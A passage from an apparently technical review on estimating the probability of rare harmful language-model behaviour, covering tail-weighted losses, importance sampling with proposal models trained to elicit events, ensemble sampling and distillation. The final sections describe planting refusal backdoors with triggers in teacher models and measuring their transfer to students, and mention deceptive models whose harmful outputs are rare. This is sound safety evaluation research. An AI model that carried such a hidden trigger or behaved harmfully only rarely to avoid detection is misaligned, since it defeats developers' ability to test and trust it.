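| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

For the linear model, the tail penalty improved tail calibration by 65% and made overall calibration 187% worse. The improvement was still larger in absolute terms, because the model had started out well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in the tail.

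The threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the better choice in this table. It improved tail calibration by 45–49% in all three models and made the ordinary CRPS at most 0.15% worse. The tail penalty also improved calibration above the threshold, but it lowered accuracy there in every model, which suggests that the forecasts became worse at distinguishing dangerous days from calm ones. That loss may be acceptable for estimating the overall rate of harm, but not for a red team that uses the surrogate to choose which inputs to try.

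More flexible models could still be miscalibrated in the tail. With the CRPS alone, all 100 generative networks were. The 100 ordinary neural networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration as one another, but some were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others were severely wrong. These networks differed only in their random starting values and the random order of the training data. Both added terms greatly reduced this variation. They helped most when tail calibration had been very poor, and sometimes slightly worsened calibration that was already good.

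This result probably matters more for AI surrogates than any of the percentages. A developer who trains several surrogates and keeps the one with the lowest average loss is choosing almost at random with respect to performance on the tail.

### Losses for simulated physical extremes

Researchers who build surrogates for physical simulations have tested cruder weights, mostly on models that predict a single value instead of a distribution. In *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, Rudy and Sapsis (2021) trained networks to predict bursts of energy dissipation in a turbulent flow and peaks of drag on a square cylinder. Their output-weighted loss divides each squared error by the probability density of the true outcome, so the same error counts a hundred times as much on an outcome a hundred times rarer.

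Networks trained on ordinary squared error were the most accurate for common values but badly underestimated the extremes. Output weighting gave the best estimates of the extremes but also many false alarms. This is because the best prediction under weighted squared error is a weighted average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the inputs leave a 1% chance of a burst of size 10 and a 99% chance of nothing. The best prediction under ordinary squared error is 0.1, but if the burst has 100 times the weight, the best prediction is about 5. When the inputs nearly determine the outcome, the weights distort the prediction only slightly. This fits the results for the turbulent flow, where output weighting did about as well as the other special losses for the shortest forecasts but overestimated the tail for longer ones.

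Rudy and Sapsis reduced the false alarms by adding a second weight, the density of the true outcome divided by the density of the predicted one. This weight is large when the network predicts a rare value and a common one occurs. A third loss, based on relative entropy, weights outcomes by the exponential of their size. Training with either loss generally matched the tail of the true distribution better than plain output weighting did, but still gave larger errors on common values than ordinary squared error.

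On the cylinder, however, the model trained with ordinary squared error was best in nearly every comparison at ranking cases by how likely they were to be extreme. It underestimated the peaks but ranked them in roughly the right order, so a lower alarm threshold would have caught them. A team that only wants to find dangerous inputs may therefore gain nothing from a tail-weighted loss.

A much larger trial also favours mild weights. HRRRCast is a neural network that imitates a slow physical simulation of weather over the United States. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave extreme rainfall and radar echoes up to three times the normal weight in its squared-error loss, which improved forecasts of heavy rain and strong storms. Raising the limit to five brought little or no further gain and made the distribution of radar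 echoes less realistic. Removing the limit led to impossibly strong storms. A separate version trained on the CRPS had a range of forecasts that was about right for most variables but still too narrow for rain and radar echoes.

Evidence from other simulations is mixed. *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) describes a network that predicts temperature fields and does worst on the hottest cases. Giving more weight to high-loss cases did not significantly improve its test error in general, but it did reduce the error from 90 to 64 when training checked the physical equations at only a sparse set of points.

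In particle physics simulations, underestimates can do more harm than overestimates. *Accelerating multijet-merged event generation with neural network matrix element surrogates* (2025) uses a network to approximate the weight of each simulated collision, which determines how often the simulation should keep it. A second step then corrects the approximation using the true weight. One severe underestimate makes the ratio of true to approximate weight very large, which lowers the acceptance rate for every other collision. The paper therefore trains the network with a loss that avoids severe underestimates, even though the network then systematically overestimates collisions with low weights. A loss with the same asymmetry would suit a proposal distribution for importance sampling, if researchers can calculate the target's true probability for each sample.

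### Training without any extremes

All these methods require some extremes in the training data. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, tried to train a network without them. They add a penalty to the loss for the distance between the distribution of the network's outputs and a reference distribution that the researcher supplies, such as the distribution of the heaviest rainfall anywhere on a map. The penalty compares quantiles, so it remains finite even if the network initially gives extremes zero probability.

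They tested this on US rainfall maps. The network learned from half a year of paired examples to turn coarse maps into detailed ones, and the reference distribution came from 25 years of detailed data. The resulting maps closely matched the true distribution of heavy rainfall, which a network trained on squared error missed completely. But individual maps became less accurate. The typical error at each point rose by 8.13% overall, by 6–7% on maps with ordinary rainfall and by 9–10% on those with the heaviest.

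The penalty does not determine where the extremes occur. In a toy problem with one hidden peak, 20 networks with different starting values all fitted the data and approximately matched the reference distribution, but they put the peak in widely different places. Chang and Sapsis suggest treating such results as candidates for further testing, and a red team might use them the same way.

The method is circular for estimating probabilities, because the researcher has to supply the tail. When Chang and Sapsis deliberately supplied a tail that was too heavy, the network also produced rainfall that was too heavy.

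### From wind speeds to harmful outputs

The wind-speed studies forecast a single number, and the threshold-weighted score has an exact formula for the truncated normal distribution. When Wessel, Ferro and colleagues estimated the score from samples instead, training was slower and much less robust. The generative networks did learn from samples, but their tail penalty needed larger batches because too few cases in a small batch exceeded the threshold. Rudy and Sapsis point out that their own weights also become hard to calculate for outputs with many dimensions, since the data needed to estimate a density grows geometrically with the number of dimensions.

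Reducing a language model's output to a single danger score would discard information. Two surrogates could match the target's distribution of scores exactly while producing different kinds of harm, just as the 20 networks' peaks were in different places.

Strong winds are also continuous with moderate ones, and the statistical model describes both with the same few parameters. But a deceptive model's harmful outputs may have no milder versions in the data to help a surrogate learn the tail.

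The biggest difference is how rare the events are. The thresholds in the wind studies left between 2.5% and 40% of cases in the tail, or roughly 2,000 to 32,000 training examples. At a single station, 64 extremes were too few for threshold-weighted training to help much. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, collecting even 64 examples by ordinary sampling would take about 64 million runs of the target.

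## Experiments on language models with known rare-event probabilities

Importance sampling avoids most of those 64 million runs, but it needs a proposal that produces the behaviour more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2019), with agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated body. They trained a network to predict failures, using records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often. They then tested the final agent mostly in situations the network rated as dangerous. The approach relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its predecessors.

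Recent experiments on language models use events whose true probabilities can be established separately, so researchers can measure the error in each estimate. In the most successful experiments, researchers trained a copy of the target model to produce the event and corrected for the change with importance weights. With the trained copy, they can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million event from about a thousand runs or fewer, though so far only for very simple events. The estimates can still be far too low if the copy rarely produces the event in some of the ways it can occur.

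### Rare outputs from random inputs

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each input was a random string of 21 to 34 tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code or Spanish words. The model always returned its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running the model on 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest reference values are uncertain by about 50%. Each estimator was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, and plain sampling with that many runs would nearly always return zero.

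Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token according to how much that token tends to raise the model's score for the rare output, and treats every position as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

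The other two estimators fit a density model to the network's activations or scores, without searching for inputs that cause the event. The first, a baseline, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a single important direction and one containing everything else. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. For an event of probability p, the method needs about 1/√p runs if both parts contribute equally, or some 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event, but it has no advantage over plain sampling if the event depends on one part alone.

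The table gives each method's average Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. Lower is better. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4.

| Model | Best constant guess | Gaussian baseline | Recombined activations | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
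| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on interactions between tokens. The recombination method improved with many more samples, but only up to a point, and it stayed worse than importance sampling. Its remaining error therefore comes from the independence assumption, the same weakness as in the earlier example of 20 features with a shared cause.

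However, the result depends partly on the scoring. Importance sampling often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve of the form ax^c + b, fitted to the true probabilities. These are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods again without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no input that triggered the output.

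Parulekar and Liu also proposed an estimator that applies the staged approach of Eshra and colleagues to activations. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the rare token and moves copies of them at random. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations. During tuning, using a Gaussian for this distribution typically gave five times the loss of using a heavier-tailed Student-t.

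When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this splitting method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination beat splitting under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises overestimates less than underestimates, because recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs, and Parulekar and Liu attribute these underestimates to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails.

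An estimator that works on activations can estimate the probability of an output even when no search could find an input that produces it. For example, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

### A proposal made from the target

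Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and let the output vary, as it does when a deployed model samples its replies. They sample from a proposal model, a copy of the target with slightly altered parameters, trained to produce the event more often. Any output y has an exact, computable probability under both the target, P(y), and the proposal, Q(y), so the importance weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is known. The estimate is the average weight over N outputs from the proposal, with outputs outside the event counting as zero. It is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every output in the event that the target could produce.

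How much the estimate varies depends on two properties of the proposal. As before, let p be the event's probability under the target, and let P_A and Q_A be the target's and the proposal's distributions given that the event happens. Let r be the event's probability under the proposal. For an output in the event, P(y) = p · P_A(y) and Q(y) = r · Q_A(y), so

w(y) = (p/r) · P_A(y)/Q_A(y).

The average of the squared weight, again counting outputs outside the event as zero, is r · (p/r)² times the average of (P_A/Q_A)² over Q_A. That last average is 1 + χ²(P_A‖Q_A), by the definition of the chi-square divergence. Subtracting the squared mean, p², and dividing by N gives the variance of the estimate:

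Var = (p²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²(P_A‖Q_A)/r ].

Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. If the proposal is the same as the target, then r = p and the chi-square is zero, which leaves the usual error of plain sampling. If the proposal produces only the event, in the same proportions as the target, both terms are zero and a single run gives the answer.

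A proposal that produces the event more often can give a worse estimate. A proposal that produces the event in 10% of runs and has a chi-square of 1 gives a bracket of 9 + 10 = 19. One that produces it in 90% of runs but has a chi-square of 20 gives a bracket of 0.1 + 22.2 = 22.3. The second proposal needs more runs for the same accuracy, even though its runs produce the event nine times as often.

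### Why batches understate chi-square

The formula suggests training the proposal to lower the chi-square within the event, but a batch of the proposal's own outputs gives a poor measurement of it. Suppose there are two routes to the event, and the target takes the first in 90% of cases but the proposal takes it only once in 100,000. The chi-square is then about 0.9²/10⁻⁵, or 81,000. In a batch with 64 outputs from the event, the chance of seeing the first route at least once is 0.06%. If outputs on the same route have equal weights, nearly every batch has 64 identical weights and a measured chi-square of zero, while the estimate of p is ten times too low.

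Reverse KL is much easier to measure, because it averages over behaviours the proposal produces too often, and every batch contains many of them. In this example the estimate is too low by a factor of 10, and KL(Q_A‖P_A) is 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. This divergence is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which the estimate falls short whenever a proposal leaves out some routes and covers the rest evenly.

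There is one complication, which is that calculating KL(Q_A‖P_A) requires p. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the reverse KL over all outputs, which needs only the two models' probabilities. It splits in the same way as forward KL did earlier:

KL(Q‖P) = kl(r, p) + r · KL(Q_A‖P_A) + (1 − r) · KL(Q_B‖P_B),

where Q_B and P_B are the distributions outside the event. If r is 0.5 in the two-route example, neglecting the first route adds 1.15 to the penalty, and almost every batch will show this. The penalty also doesn't have to rely on which tokens the proposal happened to choose. At each step of an output, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.

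Yang and colleagues trained one proposal with the reverse KL penalty and another with a chi-square penalty. With chi-square, the importance weights within the event were spread over many more orders of magnitude. For a whole output, the exact chi-square divergence multiplies each step's contribution by the squared weight of the text so far, which makes the penalty very unstable. They left out those multipliers because that version worked best of the ones they tried, so the experiment did not test the exact divergence.

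Reverse KL penalises the omission of a rare event less than the other divergences do, but a route that accounts for half the cases of an event is not rare within that event, and omitting it incurs a penalty of r × 0.69. The penalty for omitting a small route is still very small. If training never discovers a route, the penalty doesn't recover it, and the proposal's outputs don't show that it is missing.

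### Forward KL and the source of the samples

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also tried a forward KL penalty, measured on the target's outputs. The event was the token "ActionCode" appearing within ten tokens of text, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Almost no batch from the target contains the token, so the penalty kept the proposal close to the target on ordinary text but failed to control the weights within the event. Applying the reverse KL penalty only to outputs that contain the event also gave worse results. Early batches contained no such outputs, so the penalty did not restrain the proposal in the first steps of training.

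A third alternative worked about as well as the chosen method. It samples text from the proposal but computes forward KL on the next-token probabilities at each step, as some developers do when they train a student on its own outputs. In a test with profane text, the pooled estimate was 94% of the true probability with this penalty and 98% with reverse KL. The source of the text seems to have mattered more than the direction of the divergence, although each comparison was a single test.

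### How the training works

Training lasts 300 steps. At each one, the current proposal writes 128 outputs, and training adjusts its weights to raise the average of

search signal − λ × reverse KL penalty.

The search signal, which Yang and colleagues call the "surrogate", is a quantity that rises as the event becomes more likely, even when no output in the batch contains the event. For a single token, it is the log probability that the proposal gives that token, averaged over steps. The signal can also favour outputs outside the event, because these only waste runs. Missing part of the event is much worse, because the proposal then rarely samples those outputs and the estimate comes out too low. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a proposal to produce the word "connect" and using it for events that also required other words or accepted alternatives. In both cases, the error grew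 as the event became less like the signal.

The penalty strength λ is hard to choose in advance. If it is too low, the proposal concentrates on a few routes and the estimates are far too small, but if it is too high, the event remains too rare. Training therefore adjusts λ using the effective sample size divided by the number of samples. While fewer than 10% of the outputs contain the event, λ rises if this ratio for the whole batch is below 0.005. Once 10% do, λ rises if the ratio among the outputs with the event is below 0.1.

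A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a chi-square of 9 within the event if the batch includes every important route. If the event also appears in 30% of outputs, the variance formula predicts a relative error of about 50% from 128 runs. The errors in the experiments were much larger, as expected if the batches understated the chi-square.

### Results on 319 events

The experiments used events from two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In 246 of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in a short continuation of a prompt such as "Once upon a time". Their probabilities range from about one in a thousand to one in a billion.

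Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion token with a 10% error by counting its occurrences would take about 10¹¹ runs. Yang and colleagues instead added up the probabilities that the target model assigned to the token at each step, stopping when the token first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the event's probability, and every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. With a million runs, the error was about 1% even for the rarest tokens.

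The table shows the number of runs and the computing time needed for 95% of GPT-2 estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The number of runs excludes the 38,400 used for training, but the computing time includes them.

| Length of output | Runs, plain sampling | Runs, trained proposal | Time, plain sampling | Time, trained proposal |
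|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 12 days | 11 minutes |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 25 days | 37 minutes |

The time saving here ranged from 949-fold to 1,750-fold. It shrank as the required accuracy rose, but its average stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level and length that Yang and colleagues report. For ten-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many runs as GPT-2.

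With 128 runs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish a benign system from a deceptive one if their rates differ as much as Xu expects. Relative squared error would have made some of the worst results look good, because it can never exceed 1 for an underestimate. On that measure, the token "TheNitrome" showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling, although its estimates were the least accurate and mostly too low.

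The gains were smaller for events that required three words. When the words had to appear in a fixed order within ten tokens, the rarest event had a probability of 1.25 in a million, and the trained proposal was 35 times more efficient than plain sampling, even after counting the training. When the words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover six possible orders, and the best gain was 11-fold. For three-word events with probabilities of about one in ten thousand or more, plain sampling was more efficient once training was counted.

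Other ways of using the same search signal did worse. Training the proposal to imitate the highest-scoring of many generated outputs concentrated it on those outputs and led to severe underestimates. Yang and colleagues also tested a random-walk method by Dorman and colleagues on five tokens, with slightly more computing time than their own method. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common tokens but never found the other three, which had probabilities below one in 100,000. The trained proposals estimated all five probabilities to within a factor of 1.6.

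### Estimates for harmful replies

Token events are easy to check but are not harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests that safety-trained models normally refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Many of the requests therefore have a small but nonzero probability of receiving a harmful answer.

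Their proposals are versions of the target that produce harmful answers more often, mixed with the target itself so that every token the target could produce has a nonzero probability. They choose the proposal with the lowest forward KL from P_A, the target's distribution of harmful answers. This KL averages over harmful answers alone, so it avoids the small multiplier p that weakens ordinary forward KL. Calculating it requires some harmful answers to begin with, and the importance weights can correct only for the kinds that appear among them.

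The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs, so 500 runs were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Results were similar for sycophancy and invented facts, with the largest gains where the behaviour was rarest. But the reference values come from only 10,000 runs per request. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many runs, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference value of zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rarer answers. For one request to the model Phi-4, they report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by sampling.

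### Sampling without a separate proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every token from the target, without a separate proposal. They start many outputs at once, each with an equal share of the total weight. At regular intervals, they pause and group the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the event, then copy some and discard others so that every group has about the same number. Each group keeps its total weight. For example, if a group of 10 promising outputs grows to 100, each output's weight falls to a tenth of what it was. The final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

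Bad grouping makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, where the toxic continuation had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best groupings used the model's internal activations early in the text and a toxicity score later, and needed about half as many runs as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout took 2.6 times as many runs as plain sampling, and random grouping took more than five times as many.

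In this comparison, Angell and colleagues' method also did worse than plain sampling. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 repetitions, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling with the same number of runs and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the best grouping. All three standard deviations are larger than the probability being estimated. The averages are less informative, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic outputs in a million.

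A twofold gain is tiny compared with the gains from trained proposals on rarer events, but an ensemble's samples remain valid if the definition of the event changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Most versions of the ensemble estimated the new probability to within about 2%, without any new runs. The samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the correct value, because a proposal built for severe toxicity rarely produces the milder toxicity that the lower threshold includes.

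### What the proposals give up

A trained proposal is a very poor model of the target's ordinary behaviour. In the five-token comparison, the events had true probabilities between one in 1,600 and one in 70 million, but they appeared in 17% to 62% of the proposals' outputs. The rest of the output may also be distorted. Early in training, the procedure allows the effective sample size to fall to 0.5% of the number of samples, where a thousand outputs from the proposal are as informative about the target's typical text as five outputs from the target.

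The estimates are usable only because the researcher can calculate both models' exact probabilities for each output and correct for the difference. Someone who can see the target's text but not its probabilities can't do this. The target also has to process every sample, so each run takes slightly more compute than in plain sampling, and the method saves compute only by needing fewer runs. Each new event or prompt needs its own proposal, or at least a new check that an old one still covers it.

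### From tokens to real harms

Token events are a good test of whether a method can control importance weights, because a token can appear after many different texts and at any position, and the weight of a 50-token output is the product of 50 ratios. A method that fails on these events is unlikely to work on harder ones.

But success on tokens may not carry over to harmful behaviour, because a token has an almost perfect search signal. The model calculates the token's probability at every step, and raising it leads directly to the event. For a harmful plan, there may be no comparable number. Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that the harm requires as the signal. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes something important, the condition could be that it issues a command to delete files. Their experiments with three-word events suggest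 that gains shrink quickly as an event needs more parts, even when the signal includes every part.

The different ways a model can come to produce a particular token may also be unusually easy to cover, because making that token more likely everywhere covers most of them at once. Harmful plans may share no single feature that training could amplify in this way. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out, and that the behaviours people fear involve long chains of text or actions.

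Experiments on realistic harms also need a judge, usually another model, to decide whether each output is harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated probability will be at least about 10⁻⁴ even if the target never does anything harmful, and importance sampling will reproduce that error. The reference values for tokens avoid this problem, but they depend on a calculation that is possible only because the event is simple. So far, researchers have checked estimates down to 10⁻⁹ for harmless tokens and to about 10⁻⁴ for harmful answers.

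An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be far off for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to deceive the target model. For one request to Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

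## Distillation experiments: what the student keeps of the teacher's rare behaviour

Unlike a trained proposal, a distilled student can run without the target (the teacher). But the student may lose one of the teacher's rare behaviours, or learn a broader version of it.

### Who writes the text and which divergence compares the models

In token-level distillation, developers run the teacher and the student on the same text, measure a divergence between their next-token probability distributions at every position, and train the student to lower the total. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, separate two choices that developers often make together: which model writes the text and which divergence to use. The teacher writes the text in off-policy distillation, and the student does in on-policy distillation.

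Whether the teacher or the student generates the training outputs determines how often the student is trained on positions within a harmful answer. When the teacher generates them, the forward KLs at each position add up to the forward KL between complete outputs, so a harmful answer is weighted only by the teacher's probability p of producing it. When the student generates them, the answer is weighted by the student's probability q, so a student that never begins such an answer gets no training on how the teacher would continue it.

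The choice of divergence mostly affects how spread out the student's predictions are. Zucchet and Linderman prove that after training on forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL, so a student that can't match its teacher is too uncertain. Reverse KL has no such formula. It usually makes the student too concentrated, although in a small simulation it had the opposite effect when the teacher was very hard to imitate. If the student can match the teacher and starts out close to it, the two divergences train it in the same way.

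To compare the two choices, they distilled three Qwen3 teachers into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model generated the text. Changing which model generated the text had an effect two to three times smaller. They ran each combination only once. In Yang and colleagues' test with profane text, the choice of generating model seemed to matter more than the divergence, but that test measured how well a proposal covered one event, not its overall spread.

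This suggests that forward KL will tend to cause false alarms in a surrogate, and reverse KL will tend to cause omissions. But entropy is an average over all positions, so a student can have too much entropy overall and still give almost no probability to a particular harmful answer.

### What the top k tokens leave out

Modern vocabularies contain 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so storing the teacher's probability for every vocabulary token at each position in the text takes a lot of space. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, a trillion tokens of text would require 128 petabytes. Developers therefore usually keep only the probabilities of the teacher's k most likely tokens at each position, with k often between 10 and 128.

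Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens can distort the tail in either direction. Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, thousands of others share the remaining 0.1, and developers keep the top three. If they compare the student's full distribution with this shortened list, the best student gives the three tokens 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and the rest nothing. If they instead rescale both models' probabilities for the three tokens to add up to 1, a student that gives them 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 gets a perfect score, even though it puts 91% of its probability on other tokens.

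Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) studied the first distortion and proposed a remedy in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. They draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, instead of keeping the most likely ones, and use the frequencies as the student's target. A token with a probability of 1% then gets 1% of the target on average. They trained students with 300 million parameters from a teacher with 3 billion. Without distillation, the student's log loss was 2.81. The calibration error in the table is the typical gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy.

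| What the student sees of the teacher | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top 50 tokens and the total for the rest | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Training on the top 12 tokens was worse than no distillation, while training on 12 random tokens did as well as training on the full distribution. This is because the update from the random tokens differed in direction by 4° from the update that the full distribution would give, compared with 58° for the top 12 and 30° for the top 300.

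Random sampling gives the right targets on average, but it doesn't solve the shortage of data on rare tokens. With 50 draws per position, a one-in-a-million token appears at about one position in 20,000, where its target is 2% instead of 0.0001%. Anshumann and colleagues also tried sampling from other distributions and correcting with importance weights. Sampling all tokens with equal probability would include many more rare ones, but it made the estimates so noisy that training failed.

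The second distortion arises because the rescaled loss depends only on the ratios between the kept tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the full training update equals the rescaled one plus a term for the tail. Rescaling drops this term, so the loss doesn't correct the tail's total probability when it drifts. In their main test, a Llama teacher put 2.2% of its probability outside its top 256 tokens. The student's share outside those tokens started at 5.0%, then rose to 7.8% with the rescaled loss but fell to 4.7% with the full distribution. Adding the ordinary log loss on the text to the rescaled loss lowered the final share to 5.4%.

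The drift can be much worse in on-policy training, as Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found with reverse KL on the top 16 tokens. A student that chooses more tail tokens writes stranger text, on which the teacher is itself less certain, so the tail grows further. In one pair of models, the student's tail probability reached about 60%. Their remedy adds one artificial token that carries all the remaining probability, so the loss gains the term

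p_tail · ln(p_tail/q_tail),

where p_tail is the student's total for the tail and q_tail is the teacher's. This kept the student's tail close to zero and raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 68.8% to 77.9%. For a Llama student the gain was larger, from 31.3% to 50.8%. The benefit shrinks when the student is already close to the teacher or when k is large. The effect of a tail token also depends on which model selects the top k. In self-distillation experiments where the student selected them, Zucchet and Linderman found that a tail token made the student's entropy higher as k fell.

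Developers with access to the teacher's weights can avoid the top-k approximation. The teacher's final activations, a few thousand numbers per position, determine its whole next-token distribution, so developers can store these and recalculate the probabilities later. In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, this gave a Llama student a perplexity of 11.66, against 12.15 for the top 256 tokens. With two Qwen teachers, however, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens did slightly better than students trained on the full distribution. In their off-policy tests, changing the teacher and student altered the remaining KL by a factor of 1.9, while raising k from 64 to 1,024 altered it by a factor of only 1.1.

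### Rare tokens and harmful events

The tail in top-k distillation is the set of unlikely next tokens at one position, whereas a harmful event is a property of a complete output. When Khanbayov and Kurban checked which tokens had gained the drifting probability, they found mostly short word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which begin many ordinary words and often fall just outside the top 256. Correcting these fragments' probabilities would improve the student's ordinary text but would reveal almost nothing about harm.

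A harmful answer may consist of likely tokens after an unlikely start. Suppose a teacher refuses a dangerous request all but once in a million times, when it begins with "Sure" and then continues predictably. The probability of the harmful answer then depends almost entirely on the probability of "Sure" as the first token. If the teacher's tail at that position totals 0.1%, "Sure" accounts for a thousandth of it. Adding a single token to represent the whole tail would teach the student the 0.1% total, but not how much of it belongs to "Sure". The censored likelihood merges the harmless outputs instead.

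An event can also be rare without containing any rare token. If a harmful plan requires twenty successive choices, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is about one in a million, yet every token is among the teacher's top two. A student that gives each choice 45% underestimates the plan's probability by a factor of eight, although its forward KL is only 0.005 at each step. In this case, improving the student's accuracy on common tokens would help more than any special treatment of rare ones.

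Tool use is a real example of a decision that depends on one token. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), a teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability on 500 prompts that called for a direct answer, but they included the token that begins a tool call on only 0.4% of those prompts. The student therefore rarely learned from the teacher's list how unlikely a tool call should be, and it made too many tool calls.

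### Students of teachers with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether students inherit rare behaviour by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The most direct tests use refusal as a harmless substitute for a dangerous act.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse almost every prompt that contained a trigger. They then trained students on either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences, with no examples of the backdoor. Some students imitated text sampled from the teacher, while others matched the teacher's probabilities for its top 1,000 tokens.

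Students trained only on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a Gemma student the same size as its teacher, with a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". When the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", the same student refused 41.5% of the time. Most of these results come from a single training run.

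None of the students reproduced the teacher's fixed refusal sentence. They worded their refusals differently, so a surrogate might inherit a type of behaviour without its exact form. Broader changes transferred more easily. Teachers trained on a set of difficult science questions improved their students' scores on related questions from 26% to 31%, even when the students were trained only on text about other subjects. According to Mansurov and colleagues, this difference arises because new knowledge alters the teacher's probabilities at many positions, while a backdoor barely alters them unless the trigger is present.

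In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) included the trigger string "tq" in 5% of the students' 3,000 prompts. They also tested six other two-letter strings to see whether each model responded specifically to "tq". The table lists the teacher's refusal rates first and the student's second.

| Model family and trigger position | "tq" | Other strings | No string |
|---|---|---|---|
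| Qwen, random position | 96% → 16% | 51% → 19% | 2.2% → 12.0% |
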